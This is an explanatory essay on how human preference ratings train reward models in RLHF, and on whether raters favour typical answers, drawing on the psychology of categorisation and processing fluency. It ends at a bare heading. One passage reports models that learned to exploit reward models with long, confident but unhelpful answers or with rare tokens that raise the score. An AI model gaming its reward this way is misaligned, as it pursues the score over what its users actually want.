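# Do human raters favour typical AI answers? Prototype effects in the preference data behind reward models

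## How human ratings train a reward model

A reward model is a program that predicts how highly people would rate an AI system's answer. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of human raters' scores for answers or their judgements of which answer is better, and then use its predictions to train the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most providers of chat assistants use some form of it. Whatever raters tend to favour, for good reasons or bad, can therefore end up in the assistant's behaviour.

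Human raters may favour typical answers. Psychologists have long known that people recognise a robin as a bird faster and more confidently than a penguin, and people often like typical things more too. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters show a similar preference when they judge AI answers, giving higher marks to more familiar and predictable text when quality is equal. They call this typicality bias and think it partly explains why assistants' answers are so alike. In their opening example, an assistant is asked for a joke about coffee five times and tells the same joke each time. That request is simple enough to follow through the whole training procedure.

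### The base model

Training starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls this kind of model a "document generator". In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

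The same probabilities also measure how predictable an existing text is. Suppose a base model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, each based on the tokens before it. Their product, 0.01, is the probability of the whole phrase. Such products shrink towards zero as texts get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −2.30, and their average, −1.15, is the log-likelihood per token. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. A stock joke repeated on thousands of web pages should score closer to zero than a joke nobody has told before, even if the new joke is funnier.

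### What raters do

Before any rating starts, developers usually train the base model further on examples of requests paired with good answers. After this step, which goes by the name of instruction tuning, the model responds to a request for a joke with a joke. It can also produce several. Say it produces these two, both of which come from Zhang and colleagues:

- Answer A: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!"
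- Answer B: "Espresso may not solve all your problems, but it's a good shot."

A rater reads both and picks A.

This choice between two answers is the most common rating task. Lambert explains that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, a "chosen" answer is only the one the rater preferred of the two, and both may have been poor.

The details vary from project to project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model family that set the pattern for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions, but any two of them agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%.

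*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent public dataset, built at the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA hired more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions through two outside firms. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale, with three steps from "slightly better" to "much better" for each answer, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

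The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and left a pair out of reward-model training if its average rounded to zero, meaning a tie. This removes pairs on which the raters' leanings cancel out, but a small, irrelevant preference can still decide a close pair if all three raters share it. The pair then enters the data as a slight preference.

Other projects ask raters for scores. For *HelpSteer*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness served as the overall score. It had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, and the four narrower scores together explained 73% of its variation. The other 27% may be noise, or it may reflect qualities that raters weren't asked to score. Zhang and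 colleagues later used this dataset to test for typicality bias.

Ordinary users also supply ratings when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two versions of a reply. They follow no guidelines, and the developer knows little about the reasons for their choices.

### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger answer wins more often, though not always. In the usual notation each answer has a reward *r*, which can be any number, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

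P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the reward model gives the mugging joke 1.2 and the espresso joke 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, the probability that a rater prefers the mugging joke is 1/1.45, or 69%. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so a single reward can't be interpreted on its own. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%.

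The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs one number for a request and an answer together, instead of probabilities for the next token. At first those numbers are arbitrary. Training then computes a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to that choice. With the rewards above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. After each batch of choices, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the penalty, which raises the rewards of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. Choices to which the model had given a low probability have a larger effect on the adjustment.

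If 69 of every 100 raters preferred the mugging joke, the penalty on this pair would be lowest at a reward difference of 0.8. The difference in effect reflects what share of raters preferred each answer, but not why. Lambert notes that developers also commonly reduce graded ratings to a simple choice of winner before training, so the strength of each preference is often lost.

In practice most pairs get only a few votes, so the reward model has to generalise. It is trained on tens of thousands of different pairs, learns whatever features of text go with winning, and applies them to answers that no rater has seen. OpenAI's researchers tested whether reward models also generalise to new raters. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the raters whose choices had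 been used in training. So most of what the reward models learned was common to the raters. That is reassuring if the raters share a sense of quality, but less so if they also share a bias, because the bias would carry over just as well.

### Training the language model

The instruction-tuned language model now receives many requests, including the one for a coffee joke. It writes an answer to each, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. No human reads these answers. If the reward model gives the mugging joke 1.2 and most other coffee jokes less, the language model will produce the mugging joke more often with each round.

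Without a constraint, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model only approximates what people want, and enough training against it pushes the language model towards outputs where the approximation fails. Lambert describes models that drifted into long, confident answers that were no more useful, or repeated rare tokens that happened to raise the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, multiplied by β, a setting that controls the penalty's weight.

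In an invented example, the starting model produced the mugging joke 5% of the time, and training has raised this to 20%. The probability has quadrupled, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The KL divergence is the average of such logarithms over everything the model now writes. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14, which reduces the joke's reward from 1.2 to 1.06, so the change was still well worthwhile. With β at 1, the penalty is the full 1.39, which reduces the reward to −0.19. The espresso joke would then be the better choice, because its reward is 0.4 and it has no penalty at its old probability. Raising β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point, which in most implementations is the instruction-tuned model, but limits how far training can increase the reward.

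Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, most often with direct preference optimization. This approach uses the same human choices and the same Bradley–Terry assumption about them.

### How much human ratings still matter

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, name two main kinds of reinforcement learning for language models after base training. One uses human feedback, and the other uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Automatic checks have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, but they can't judge a joke about coffee. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 similarly notes that no program can easily verify a story's creativity, pace or plot. Open-ended tasks like these have many acceptable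 answers, so a preference for typical ones can affect the ratings most. The two kinds of reward can also be used together. By Lambert's account, the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ended with a stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

AI models have also taken over part of the rating because they cost less. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI model's preference at less than a cent. But AI ratings are often based on human ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gathered about a million preference pairs in its first stage. People labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and AI models then produced "silver" labels guided by the human preferences. A bias in the gold labels could pass into the silver ones.

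Nobody outside the leading companies knows the proportions of human and AI feedback they use. Lambert says so outright, and adds that the industry still sees human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work often finds AI ratings about as good. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, write that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". In 2025, the HelpSteer3 team noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest AI models. This evidence is testimony and circumstantial, with no published figures, but all of it suggests that human feedback remains important.

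Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings have little noise and more bias. If human raters generally favoured typical answers, human data would be more biased than this rule suggests. Collecting more ratings would not correct the problem, because it averages out noise but not a bias that raters share.

### The part of the score that may not be quality

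A rater who picks one joke over another may be weighing wit, clarity, tone and length at once. Oprea and Bâra (2026) observe in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the reward model receives only the final choice, which makes it hard to infer which quality led to that choice. Zhang and colleagues propose that typicality is another unrecorded influence. They write the reward as the answer's true quality, plus a weight α times the answer's log-likelihood under a base model, plus noise. If α is zero, raters have no typicality bias.

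Suppose the mugging joke has a log-likelihood per token of −1.5 and the espresso joke has one of −2.5, a gap of 1. The 69% vote fixed the difference in reward at 0.8. If α is 0, all of that difference comes from quality. If α is 0.3, the mugging joke is better by only 0.5, and if α is 0.8, the jokes are equally good and typicality alone decided the vote. If α is 1, the espresso joke is better but still loses the vote. The recorded choices are identical in all four cases, and so is the reward model that fits them. If human raters do score typical answers higher at equal quality, the reward model cannot separate that part of the score from the rest.

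## The typicality gradient in human categorisation

Whether raters favour typical answers is a question about human judgement, and psychologists were studying part of it decades before anyone trained a reward model. In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people how well various things fitted their idea of a fruit, a vehicle or a weapon. Participants readily said that some members of a category were better examples than others, and they largely agreed on which. Most theorists of the time treated a category as a set with a strict definition, in which all members had equal standing.

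Psychologists use "typicality" to mean how good an example of its category something is. The less typical a member of a category is, the longer people take to classify it, the less confident they feel and the less they agree with each other. These changes together form the typicality gradient.

### What makes a member typical

Rosch collected ratings of 50 to 60 members for each of six common categories. Her scale ran from 1, for a very good example, to 7, for a poor fit or something outside the category. Chair and sofa ranked near the top for furniture, and vase and telephone ranked far lower. Orange and apple were rated among the best examples of fruit, while olive and tomato were rated as poor ones.

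Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain this order. They chose 20 members of each category, ranging from good to bad examples, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. They weighted each attribute by the number of members in the category that had it, then added up the weights of an item's attributes to get its score. As an invented example, suppose students describe an apple as something you eat (true of all 20 fruits), something that grows on trees (14) and red (5). The apple scores 39. An olive, described as something you eat (20) that has a stone (6) and tastes salty (1), scores 27. A high score means that the item shares many attributes with the rest of the category. Rosch and Mervis called this family resemblance, a term they took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

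The scores closely matched the typicality ratings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 in all six categories. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to every member, and the other two had none. The one for fruit, "you eat it", is also true of bread. The five most typical fruits shared 16 attributes, while the five least typical shared none. For vehicles the counts were 36 and 2. Rosch and Mervis suspect that people feel so sure a definition of fruit must exist because they think of oranges and apples, which have a lot in common.

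These are only correlations, and people's long experience with fruit and furniture might explain both the ratings and the lists. So Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings, which let them control how many letters each string shared with the others. Participants learned the strings with the most overlap more easily, identified them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical. Shared features can therefore produce a typicality gradient even among unfamiliar, meaningless items.

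Rosch later stressed that her principles describe how categories form in a culture and are not a model of how adults process them. So none of this explains what happens in a person's mind during the half-second or so it takes to classify something.

### Why people classify typical members faster

Researchers study categorisation using sentence verification. In the usual form, participants read sentences such as "Peas are vegetables" and decide as fast as they can whether each one is true (Gruenenfelder, 2020). Researchers assume that participants know the answers and focus mainly on response times. People are faster to confirm that a sparrow is a bird than that a hawk is one.

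Rips, Shoben and Smith published one of the first such experiments in 1973, in *Semantic Distance and the Verification of Semantic Relations*. They timed how quickly people confirmed sentences that paired the names of birds and mammals with larger categories, and had people rate how closely the words in each pair were related. People confirmed sentences faster when the words were more closely related. Relatedness could even outweigh the logical order of the categories. People were faster to confirm that a dog is an animal than that a dog is a mammal. A then-popular theory predicted the opposite, because it held that memory stores "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal", so getting from "dog" to "animal" should take longer.

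The three researchers followed this with a model of the process in 1974, now usually called the feature comparison model. In it, each word has a list of features in memory. Some are defining, as feathers are for birds. Others are only characteristic, such as being small, singing and perching in trees. A person who reads "A robin is a bird" goes through up to two stages:

1. The person compares all the features of "robin" and "bird", defining and characteristic together, for a quick impression of overall similarity. If the similarity is very high, the answer is an immediate yes. If it is very low, as with "A pencil is a bird", the answer is an immediate no.
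2. If the similarity is middling, the person checks only the defining features, which takes extra time.

A robin passes as a bird at the first stage. A penguin has feathers but doesn't fly, sing or perch, so it usually needs the second check, and people take longer to say yes. The model also predicts that people will be slow to reject things that resemble members of the category but don't belong to it, such as a bat when the category is birds.

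The model's weak point is its second stage, which requires a list of defining features. A year after the model appeared, Rosch and Mervis reported that categories like furniture have almost no features common to all their members. Glass and Holyoak criticised the model and favoured networks of associations, in which speed depends on the links between words. Shoben, Rips and Smith replied to them in *Issues in Semantic Memory* (1978). Gruenenfelder was still testing feature models against network models more than forty years later. The speed advantage is much better established than any explanation of it, though its size varies with how the two things named in each of the experiment's false sentences are related.

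### Disagreement at the borders

People often give different answers in hard cases, whereas checking a definition should make them slow but consistent. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students to make yes-or-no decisions about 540 item-category pairs, then repeated the task in a second session. A separate group of 24 rated typicality. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers.

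*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that in an earlier study of categorisation, about 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed when the same person came back a month later. Other researchers repeated the study in 2006 and found 19% and 10%. Verheyen and his colleagues tested 60 Belgian students twice on 132 pairs of items and categories, most of them deliberately borderline, and 16% of the answers about ordinary categories changed. Only eight of the 132 items got perfectly consistent answers, and all eight were clear members of their categories, including goldfish, tennis and hammer.

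A student's answer can change for two reasons. The student may still think of a sport as something that takes physical effort but become stricter about how much is enough, so that hiking might count one month and not the next. Or the student may switch to thinking of a sport as a competitive game, so that chess now qualifies. Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model to group the students by the criterion that best fitted their answers, and 73% of them changed groups between sessions for at least one category. The model inferred these criteria from yes-or-no answers, since nobody asked the students for their reasons. But the result suggests that some of the seemingly random variation in borderline cases comes from people applying a different standard from one day to the next.

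### Confidence and speed follow agreement

McCloskey and Glucksberg recorded only people's answers, but Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, also recorded how confident people were and how long they took. In their main experiment, 33 students at the University of Haifa, all native English speakers, saw 100 pairs such as "apple – FRUIT". For each pair, they clicked yes or no and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They went through the whole list seven times, in two sessions a week apart. Koriat and Sorka could therefore compare each answer with other people's answers and with the same person's answers on other occasions.

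| Answer | Mean confidence | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| *Compared with other people (first round)* | | |
| Item on which everyone agreed | 96 | 3.1 s |
| Majority answer to a disputed item | 85 | 4.3 s |
| Minority answer to a disputed item | 75 | 5.2 s |
| *Compared with the same person (all seven rounds)* | | |
| Item that the person always answered the same way | 90 | 2.5 s |
| The person's more frequent answer | 74 | 3.2 s |
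| The person's rarer answer | 63 | 3.7 s |

The response times are long for such simple questions because they include the click to confirm. Across the 100 items, confidence rose with the share of people who gave the most common answer (a correlation of 0.62), and response time fell (−0.65). On the same disputed item, people who chose the majority answer were also faster and more confident on average than people who chose the minority answer, and the gap widened as the majority grew. Thirty-one of the 33 participants showed this pattern in their confidence. An earlier pencil-and-paper version with 21 students gave a similar result, with confidence at 89 for majority answers and 82 for minority ones.

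Students' confidence predicted whether they would repeat an answer even in the first round, before repetition could have made them more confident. First-round answers that a student repeated at least three times in the other six rounds had a mean confidence of 86 and took 4.1 seconds. Those that the student repeated less often had a mean confidence of 62 and took 6.1 seconds.

Koriat and Sorka explain all this with the self-consistency model, which Koriat first developed for general-knowledge questions. According to the model, people decide whether an egg is an animal on the spot, using whatever comes to mind, rather than recalling a stored answer. When the researchers asked nine people to write down their thoughts about the egg, one reason in favour was "eggs come from chicken", and one against was that eggs cannot breathe. Some of the reasons were hardly logical, but each one supported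 either yes or no.

In the simplest version of the model, every item has a large pool of such cues, and people with a similar background share most of it. A person draws cues one at a time and stops if three in a row point the same way. Otherwise, they draw seven and go with the majority. Confidence depends on how well the drawn cues agree, which the researchers measure as 1 − √(*pq*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of cues for and against. The index is 1 if all the cues agree, 0.65 if six of seven agree, and 0.51 if four of seven agree, which is close to its minimum of 0.5.

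Suppose that 70% of the cues for "coconut – FRUIT" favour yes. The model then predicts that about 87% of people will say yes, because a majority vote among several cues magnifies the imbalance in the pool. The other 13% happened to draw samples that favoured no, and such samples are nearly always mixed. In a full draw of seven cues, the chance that six or more favour yes is 33%, and the chance that six or more favour no is 0.4%. People in the minority have therefore usually gone through more cues, and more conflicting ones, than people in the majority, so they are slower and less sure even though they reasoned in the same way.

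The model also implies that changing the available cues should change answers and confidence together. In another experiment, Koriat and Sorka had 36 students read a short passage before each of ten questions and imagine themselves in the situation. Some passages were neutral, and others encouraged the less common answer. The share of students who gave that answer rose from 42% after a neutral passage to 64% after one that encouraged it, and it became the majority answer on whether dancing and fishing are sports and whether architecture is a science. Students were more confident in the usual answer after a neutral passage, but after a passage that encouraged the less common answer, those who gave that answer were more confident (83 against 72).

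The researchers had 11 other students rate the typicality of the same items on a nine-point scale. Typicality correlated at 0.90 with the share of people who accepted an item as a member. People took 3.5 seconds on average to say yes to a typical item and 4.8 to an atypical one. They took 5.7 seconds to say no to a typical item and 4.6 to an atypical one. Typicality thus speeds up a yes and slows down a no. Things far outside a category, like the cucumber among the furniture, are also quick and easy to judge.

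This account has gaps. Nobody has observed the pool of cues directly, and Koriat and Sorka themselves call the model "very rudimentary". They admit that it isn't clear what the cues for a "no" would be in a case like "chicken – FRUIT", where nothing about chickens seems to bear on the question. Typicality and agreement are also so strongly correlated that their data can't show whether typicality affects confidence beyond the effect of agreement. However, the model's main predictions have also held up in other kinds of judgement, including personal preferences.

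### What typicality is not

These gradients do not show that membership itself comes in degrees, with an olive being slightly less of a fruit than an orange. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) repeated Rosch's experiments with categories that have exact definitions, such as odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. People gave graded ratings to these too, and verified the better examples faster. Educated adults will say, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798. In a last experiment, participants first judged that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

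Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines what belongs to the category and a quicker procedure for recognising likely members. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, illustrates the difference with grandmothers. A typical grandmother has white hair and a rocking chair, but any mother of a parent is a grandmother. A gradient in ratings or response times could therefore come entirely from the recognition procedure, even if the category has sharp boundaries.

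In 1985, Lawrence Barsalou distinguished three possible sources of typicality. An item may be close to the average of its category, which is roughly what Rosch and Mervis measured. People may often come across it as a member of the category. Or it may be close to an ideal, meaning whatever would best serve the category's purpose. The ideal diet food, for example, has no calories, far fewer than the average diet food. Barsalou found that frequency and closeness to an ideal both predicted typicality ratings, in everyday categories such as fruit and in categories that people form around a goal, such as birthday presents. Closeness to the average predicted them only in the everyday categories.

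Rein, Goldwater and Markman, in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, likewise point to a broad set of categories in which people consider the ideal member the most typical. Calling a joke about coffee "typical" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the joke resembles most other coffee jokes, that everybody has heard it, or that it serves the purpose of such jokes unusually well, in which case a rater who rewards it for being typical is rewarding quality.

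An item's typicality also does not always match how often people accept it as a category member. Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, comparing the typicality of 482 items with the share of students who had accepted each one as a member. The overall correlation was 0.89, and most items lay near a smooth S-shaped curve, but 36 were well off it. Whales, dolphins and seals had higher typicality as fish than their low acceptance would suggest. Tomatoes and olives were accepted as fruits more often than their typicality predicted.

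To find out why, Hampton asked 20 more people about every item, for example whether they knew it and whether it belonged "only technically speaking". Their answers explained many of the exceptions. People gave unfamiliar things low typicality ratings even when they accepted them as members. Things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit or fever with disease, were rated as more typical but were not accepted as members more often. For living things, people seemed to rely more on outward appearance when rating typicality and more on biological facts when deciding membership.

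Participants didn't always go by the facts, though. In an earlier study, Hampton had described an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of participants said it was really a zebra. Still, the exceptions show that a typicality rating reflects familiarity, appearance and association as well as membership.

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged what a thing is or how well it represents its kind. A rater who compares two coffee jokes can see at once that both are jokes, and has to decide which is better. People might classify the stock joke faster, more confidently and with more agreement, and still prefer the other one. Rosch and Mervis warned their participants not to confuse typicality with liking. They explained that a retriever may be a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese, but that this judgement "has nothing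 to do with how well you like the thing", and one might prefer to own the Pekinese. They didn't measure liking, so their results can't show how well participants separated the two judgements. Experiments that ask about liking are needed to find out whether people also tend to like typical things better.

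## Why people tend to like typical things

In *The Typicality Ranking Task*, Djalal, Ameel and Storms (2016) measured typicality and liking in the same people. They asked 42 adults to rank pictures of everyday things from the best example of a category to the worst, regardless of liking, and then to rank the same pictures by personal preference. Each adult did this for four categories of 12 pictures. In seven of the eight categories, at least six of the 21 adults who ranked the pictures showed a statistically significant correlation between their two rankings. In the eighth, birds, five did. With only 12 pictures, a correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to be significant, so these counts leave out weaker correlations.

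Typicality and liking are correlated for some people and some categories, but these data can't show that one causes the other. Djalal and colleagues suggest that familiarity may cause both, because people tend to like things they encounter often and to think them typical.

Other researchers have found a preference for typical colours, furniture, paintings and faces. Some explained the preference for typical faces by evolution, arguing that an average face indicates a healthy mate. That would not explain why people also prefer typical watches, and typical faces turn out to be only weakly related to actual health. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, offered a more general explanation based on processing fluency, the felt ease with which someone perceives or understands something. Applied to typical things, it has three premises:

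1. People process typical things more easily than atypical ones.
2. Easy processing feels mildly good.
3. People take this good feeling for a reaction to the thing itself, and so judge it more favourably.

### Typical things are easier to process

People classify a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, but this may be because they have seen and read about more robins. Experiments with random dot patterns avoid this problem. Researchers invent a pattern, make distorted copies by moving its dots, and let people study only the copies. People later classify the original pattern faster than distorted ones, although they have never seen it. Brain scans also show less activity in a visual area at the back of the brain when people view the original pattern, called the prototype.

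However, how easily people process something depends on what they are trying to do. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) describes an experiment with androgynous faces. Participants who only had to detect faces processed the androgynous ones easily and liked them, while those who had to sort faces into male and female found them difficult and disliked them. An androgynous face is a typical human face but an atypical man's or woman's face. Similarly, a stock joke about coffee may be a typical joke but a very odd reply to a request for something original.

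### Ease feels good

In 1998 Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz showed people slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture, they flashed a faint outline of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. People recognised the pictures faster after a matching outline, and also liked them more. In another experiment, people found circles prettier when the contrast with the background was high. When asked how ugly the circles were, people rated the high-contrast ones less ugly, so being easier to see had not simply raised all ratings.

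People seem to like strong contrast because it makes things easier to see. Reber and Schwarz tested whether people like contrast itself by showing them circles for between 0.3 and 10 seconds. Contrast affected the ratings at short durations but not at 10 seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see. If people liked contrast itself, it should have affected the ratings at 10 seconds too.

Ratings can also reflect a judgement of quality without any feeling, so Winkielman and Cacioppo used electrodes to measure activity in people's facial muscles (facial electromyography). Easily processed pictures produced more activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. This happened within three seconds, before people gave any rating. The muscle used for frowning showed no difference.

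It is less clear whether ease of processing has to be surprising to feel good. Reber and colleagues suspected that people go on enjoying symmetrical patterns and prototypical faces even when they expect them to be easy to process. Twenty years later, Yoo and colleagues noted that nobody had tested this. In memory experiments, things seem familiar when they are easier to process than people expected, and absolute ease matters less. If liking works the same way, a typical answer might lose its advantage once a rater has read dozens like it.

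### People credit the feeling to the thing

Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested the last premise with background music. Participants saw pictures after related or unrelated words, and a related word made the picture easier to process. The researchers told one group that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and this group still preferred the pictures that followed related words. They told another group that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures, and the preference disappeared. So people seem to base their liking on the pleasant feeling that ease produces, and to set the feeling aside when something else could explain it.

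The same discounting limits the premise, because people may ignore a feeling of ease if they notice that it comes only from having just seen something several times. Schwarz and colleagues (2021), reviewing several decades of research, describe ease as information that people can use in judgement and choice. People can draw different conclusions from it, so a reader might take an easy text to be clear or shallow.

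Reber and colleagues also expected people to rely on the feeling of ease most when they have little motivation to think carefully. Other feelings follow this pattern, but as of 2004 researchers had not yet tested it systematically for ease. Music novices prefer typical chord progressions, while experts do not. This would fit the idea, but another possible explanation is that experts find unusual progressions easier to follow.

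### Testing the whole chain

In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) measured typicality, ease and liking together. For their first experiment, they made prototypes for two categories by placing eight dots at random on a grid for each. They then made copies of each prototype with the dots moved, at four levels of distortion. At the lowest level, each dot had a 75% chance of staying where it was, and at the two highest levels, every dot moved.

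Sixty-eight students studied 80 labelled copies, rated the attractiveness of 120 new ones on a ten-point scale, and then sorted the new ones into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could. The researchers used sorting time to measure ease. In a second experiment, 66 other students did much the same with distorted versions of a square and a diamond. In both experiments, the closer a pattern was to the prototype, the faster students sorted it and the more attractive they found it.

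| Correlation across the 120 patterns | Random dots | Square and diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and sorting time | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Sorting time and attractiveness | −0.48 | −0.78 |
| Distortion and attractiveness, with sorting time held constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

If ease fully explained the preference, and sorting time measured ease perfectly, the figures in the last row would be close to zero. A standard calculation from the other three rows splits the link between distortion and attractiveness into a part that runs through sorting time and a part that doesn't. For the random dots, the total of −0.37 splits into −0.18 through sorting time and −0.19 without it, so speed can account for about half of the preference. For the square and diamond, −0.80 splits into −0.30 and −0.50, so speed can account for a little over a third.

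The rest might reflect ease at earlier stages of vision, which a sorting task wouldn't measure. Symmetry could also matter for squares, and people may think that a square with unequal sides is a bad square. The researchers measured sorting time but didn't control it, so some other property of the patterns could have affected both speed and attractiveness. Because they averaged the ratings over all students before calculating the correlations, the results don't show how strong the preference was in any one person.

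Neither the wording of the question nor the order of the tasks affected the results. In the first experiment, half the students rated how attractive each pattern was "for an Ack" or "for a Blub", and the other half simply rated how attractive it was. In the second, some students rated first and others sorted first.

A third experiment tested whether seeing a prototype produces a pleasant feeling. Twenty-one students viewed 15 distorted copies of a prototype for one second each, and then saw the prototype for the first time. They liked it more than the prototype of a category they hadn't studied, and their smiling muscles were more active from the first second, though they did not frown less. The researchers describe the preference as "genuine, if mild".

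### Familiarity and truth

People also come to like things through repetition alone, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Typical things are often the ones people have encountered most, so the two effects are easy to confuse. The third experiment separates them, because students preferred a prototype they had never seen. Patterns they had seen once before produced no reliable increase in liking or smiling. Mere exposure usually takes several repetitions, though, so this result doesn't show that the effect is weak in general.

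Repetition can also make people like something less. Van den Bergh and Vrana found that liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was inconspicuous but fallen if it was obvious. A rater might therefore like a coffee joke because it resembles other good jokes or because it is familiar, but might also be tired of seeing it.

Ease of processing also affects judgements of truth. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before or if it is easy to read against its background, and they find sayings more convincing when they rhyme. Schwarz (2018) argues that people judge both beauty and truth partly by how easily they process something. But someone can believe an easily read statement without liking it, and these experiments varied repetition, contrast and rhyme, not typicality. A rater who marks a fluent but false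 answer as correct has made a factual error, which is not evidence that the rater prefers typical answers.

### Typical members of disliked categories

Most explanations of the preference for prototypes imply that typical things should always have an advantage, whether because people avoid unusual things, like certainty and familiarity, save mental energy on common patterns, or enjoy what is easy to process. *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences* (Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman, 2020) proposes instead that people use categories to predict what things are like, and expect typical members to have more of the category's usual qualities. For example, they expect a typical fruit to be especially sweet and a typical hooligan to be especially aggressive. If this is right, typicality should make members of a good category more likeable and members of a bad category less so.

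To test this, they again used dot patterns called Acks and Blubs, but showed each pattern next to a photograph. One category always appeared with pleasant photographs, such as a puppy, and the other with unpleasant ones, such as dental treatment. Participants then rated how much they liked new patterns, including the prototypes, from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the prototype of the pleasant category averaged 6.30 and its other new patterns 6.00. In the unpleasant category, the prototype scored lower than the others, at 4.01 against 4.20. A second experiment, with 80 students and no category names, found the same pattern. The prototype averaged 6.22 against 5.81 for the others in the pleasant category, and 3.35 against 3.68 in the unpleasant one. Averaged over both categories, typicality had no significant effect on liking in either experiment.

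In a third experiment, 57 participants also sorted the patterns. They sorted typical patterns faster in both categories, by about 32 milliseconds for each step closer to the prototype. Faster sorting went with higher liking in the pleasant category and lower liking in the unpleasant one. In the unpleasant category, the overall decline in liking with typicality was not quite significant this time.

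These results are strong evidence against any theory that typicality or ease makes people like a thing more, whatever the thing is. They don't rule out that ease adds a little pleasure, which a bad association then outweighs. The differences were small, a few tenths of a point on a nine-point scale, and Vogel and colleagues think a stronger difference in typicality might still produce a general preference. There is contrary evidence too. Reber and colleagues report that when Jamin Halberstadt, a co-author of the 2006 experiments, asked people about the relative attractiveness of unpleasant objects, they rated typical guns above atypical ones.

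The new explanation must also account for the many studies in which people preferred prototypes from neutral categories. Vogel and colleagues suggest that everyday experience is mildly positive overall, so even neutral things gain good associations. On their view, typicality should help a joke of a kind people enjoy but not a piece of spam.

### Mood and the wish for novelty

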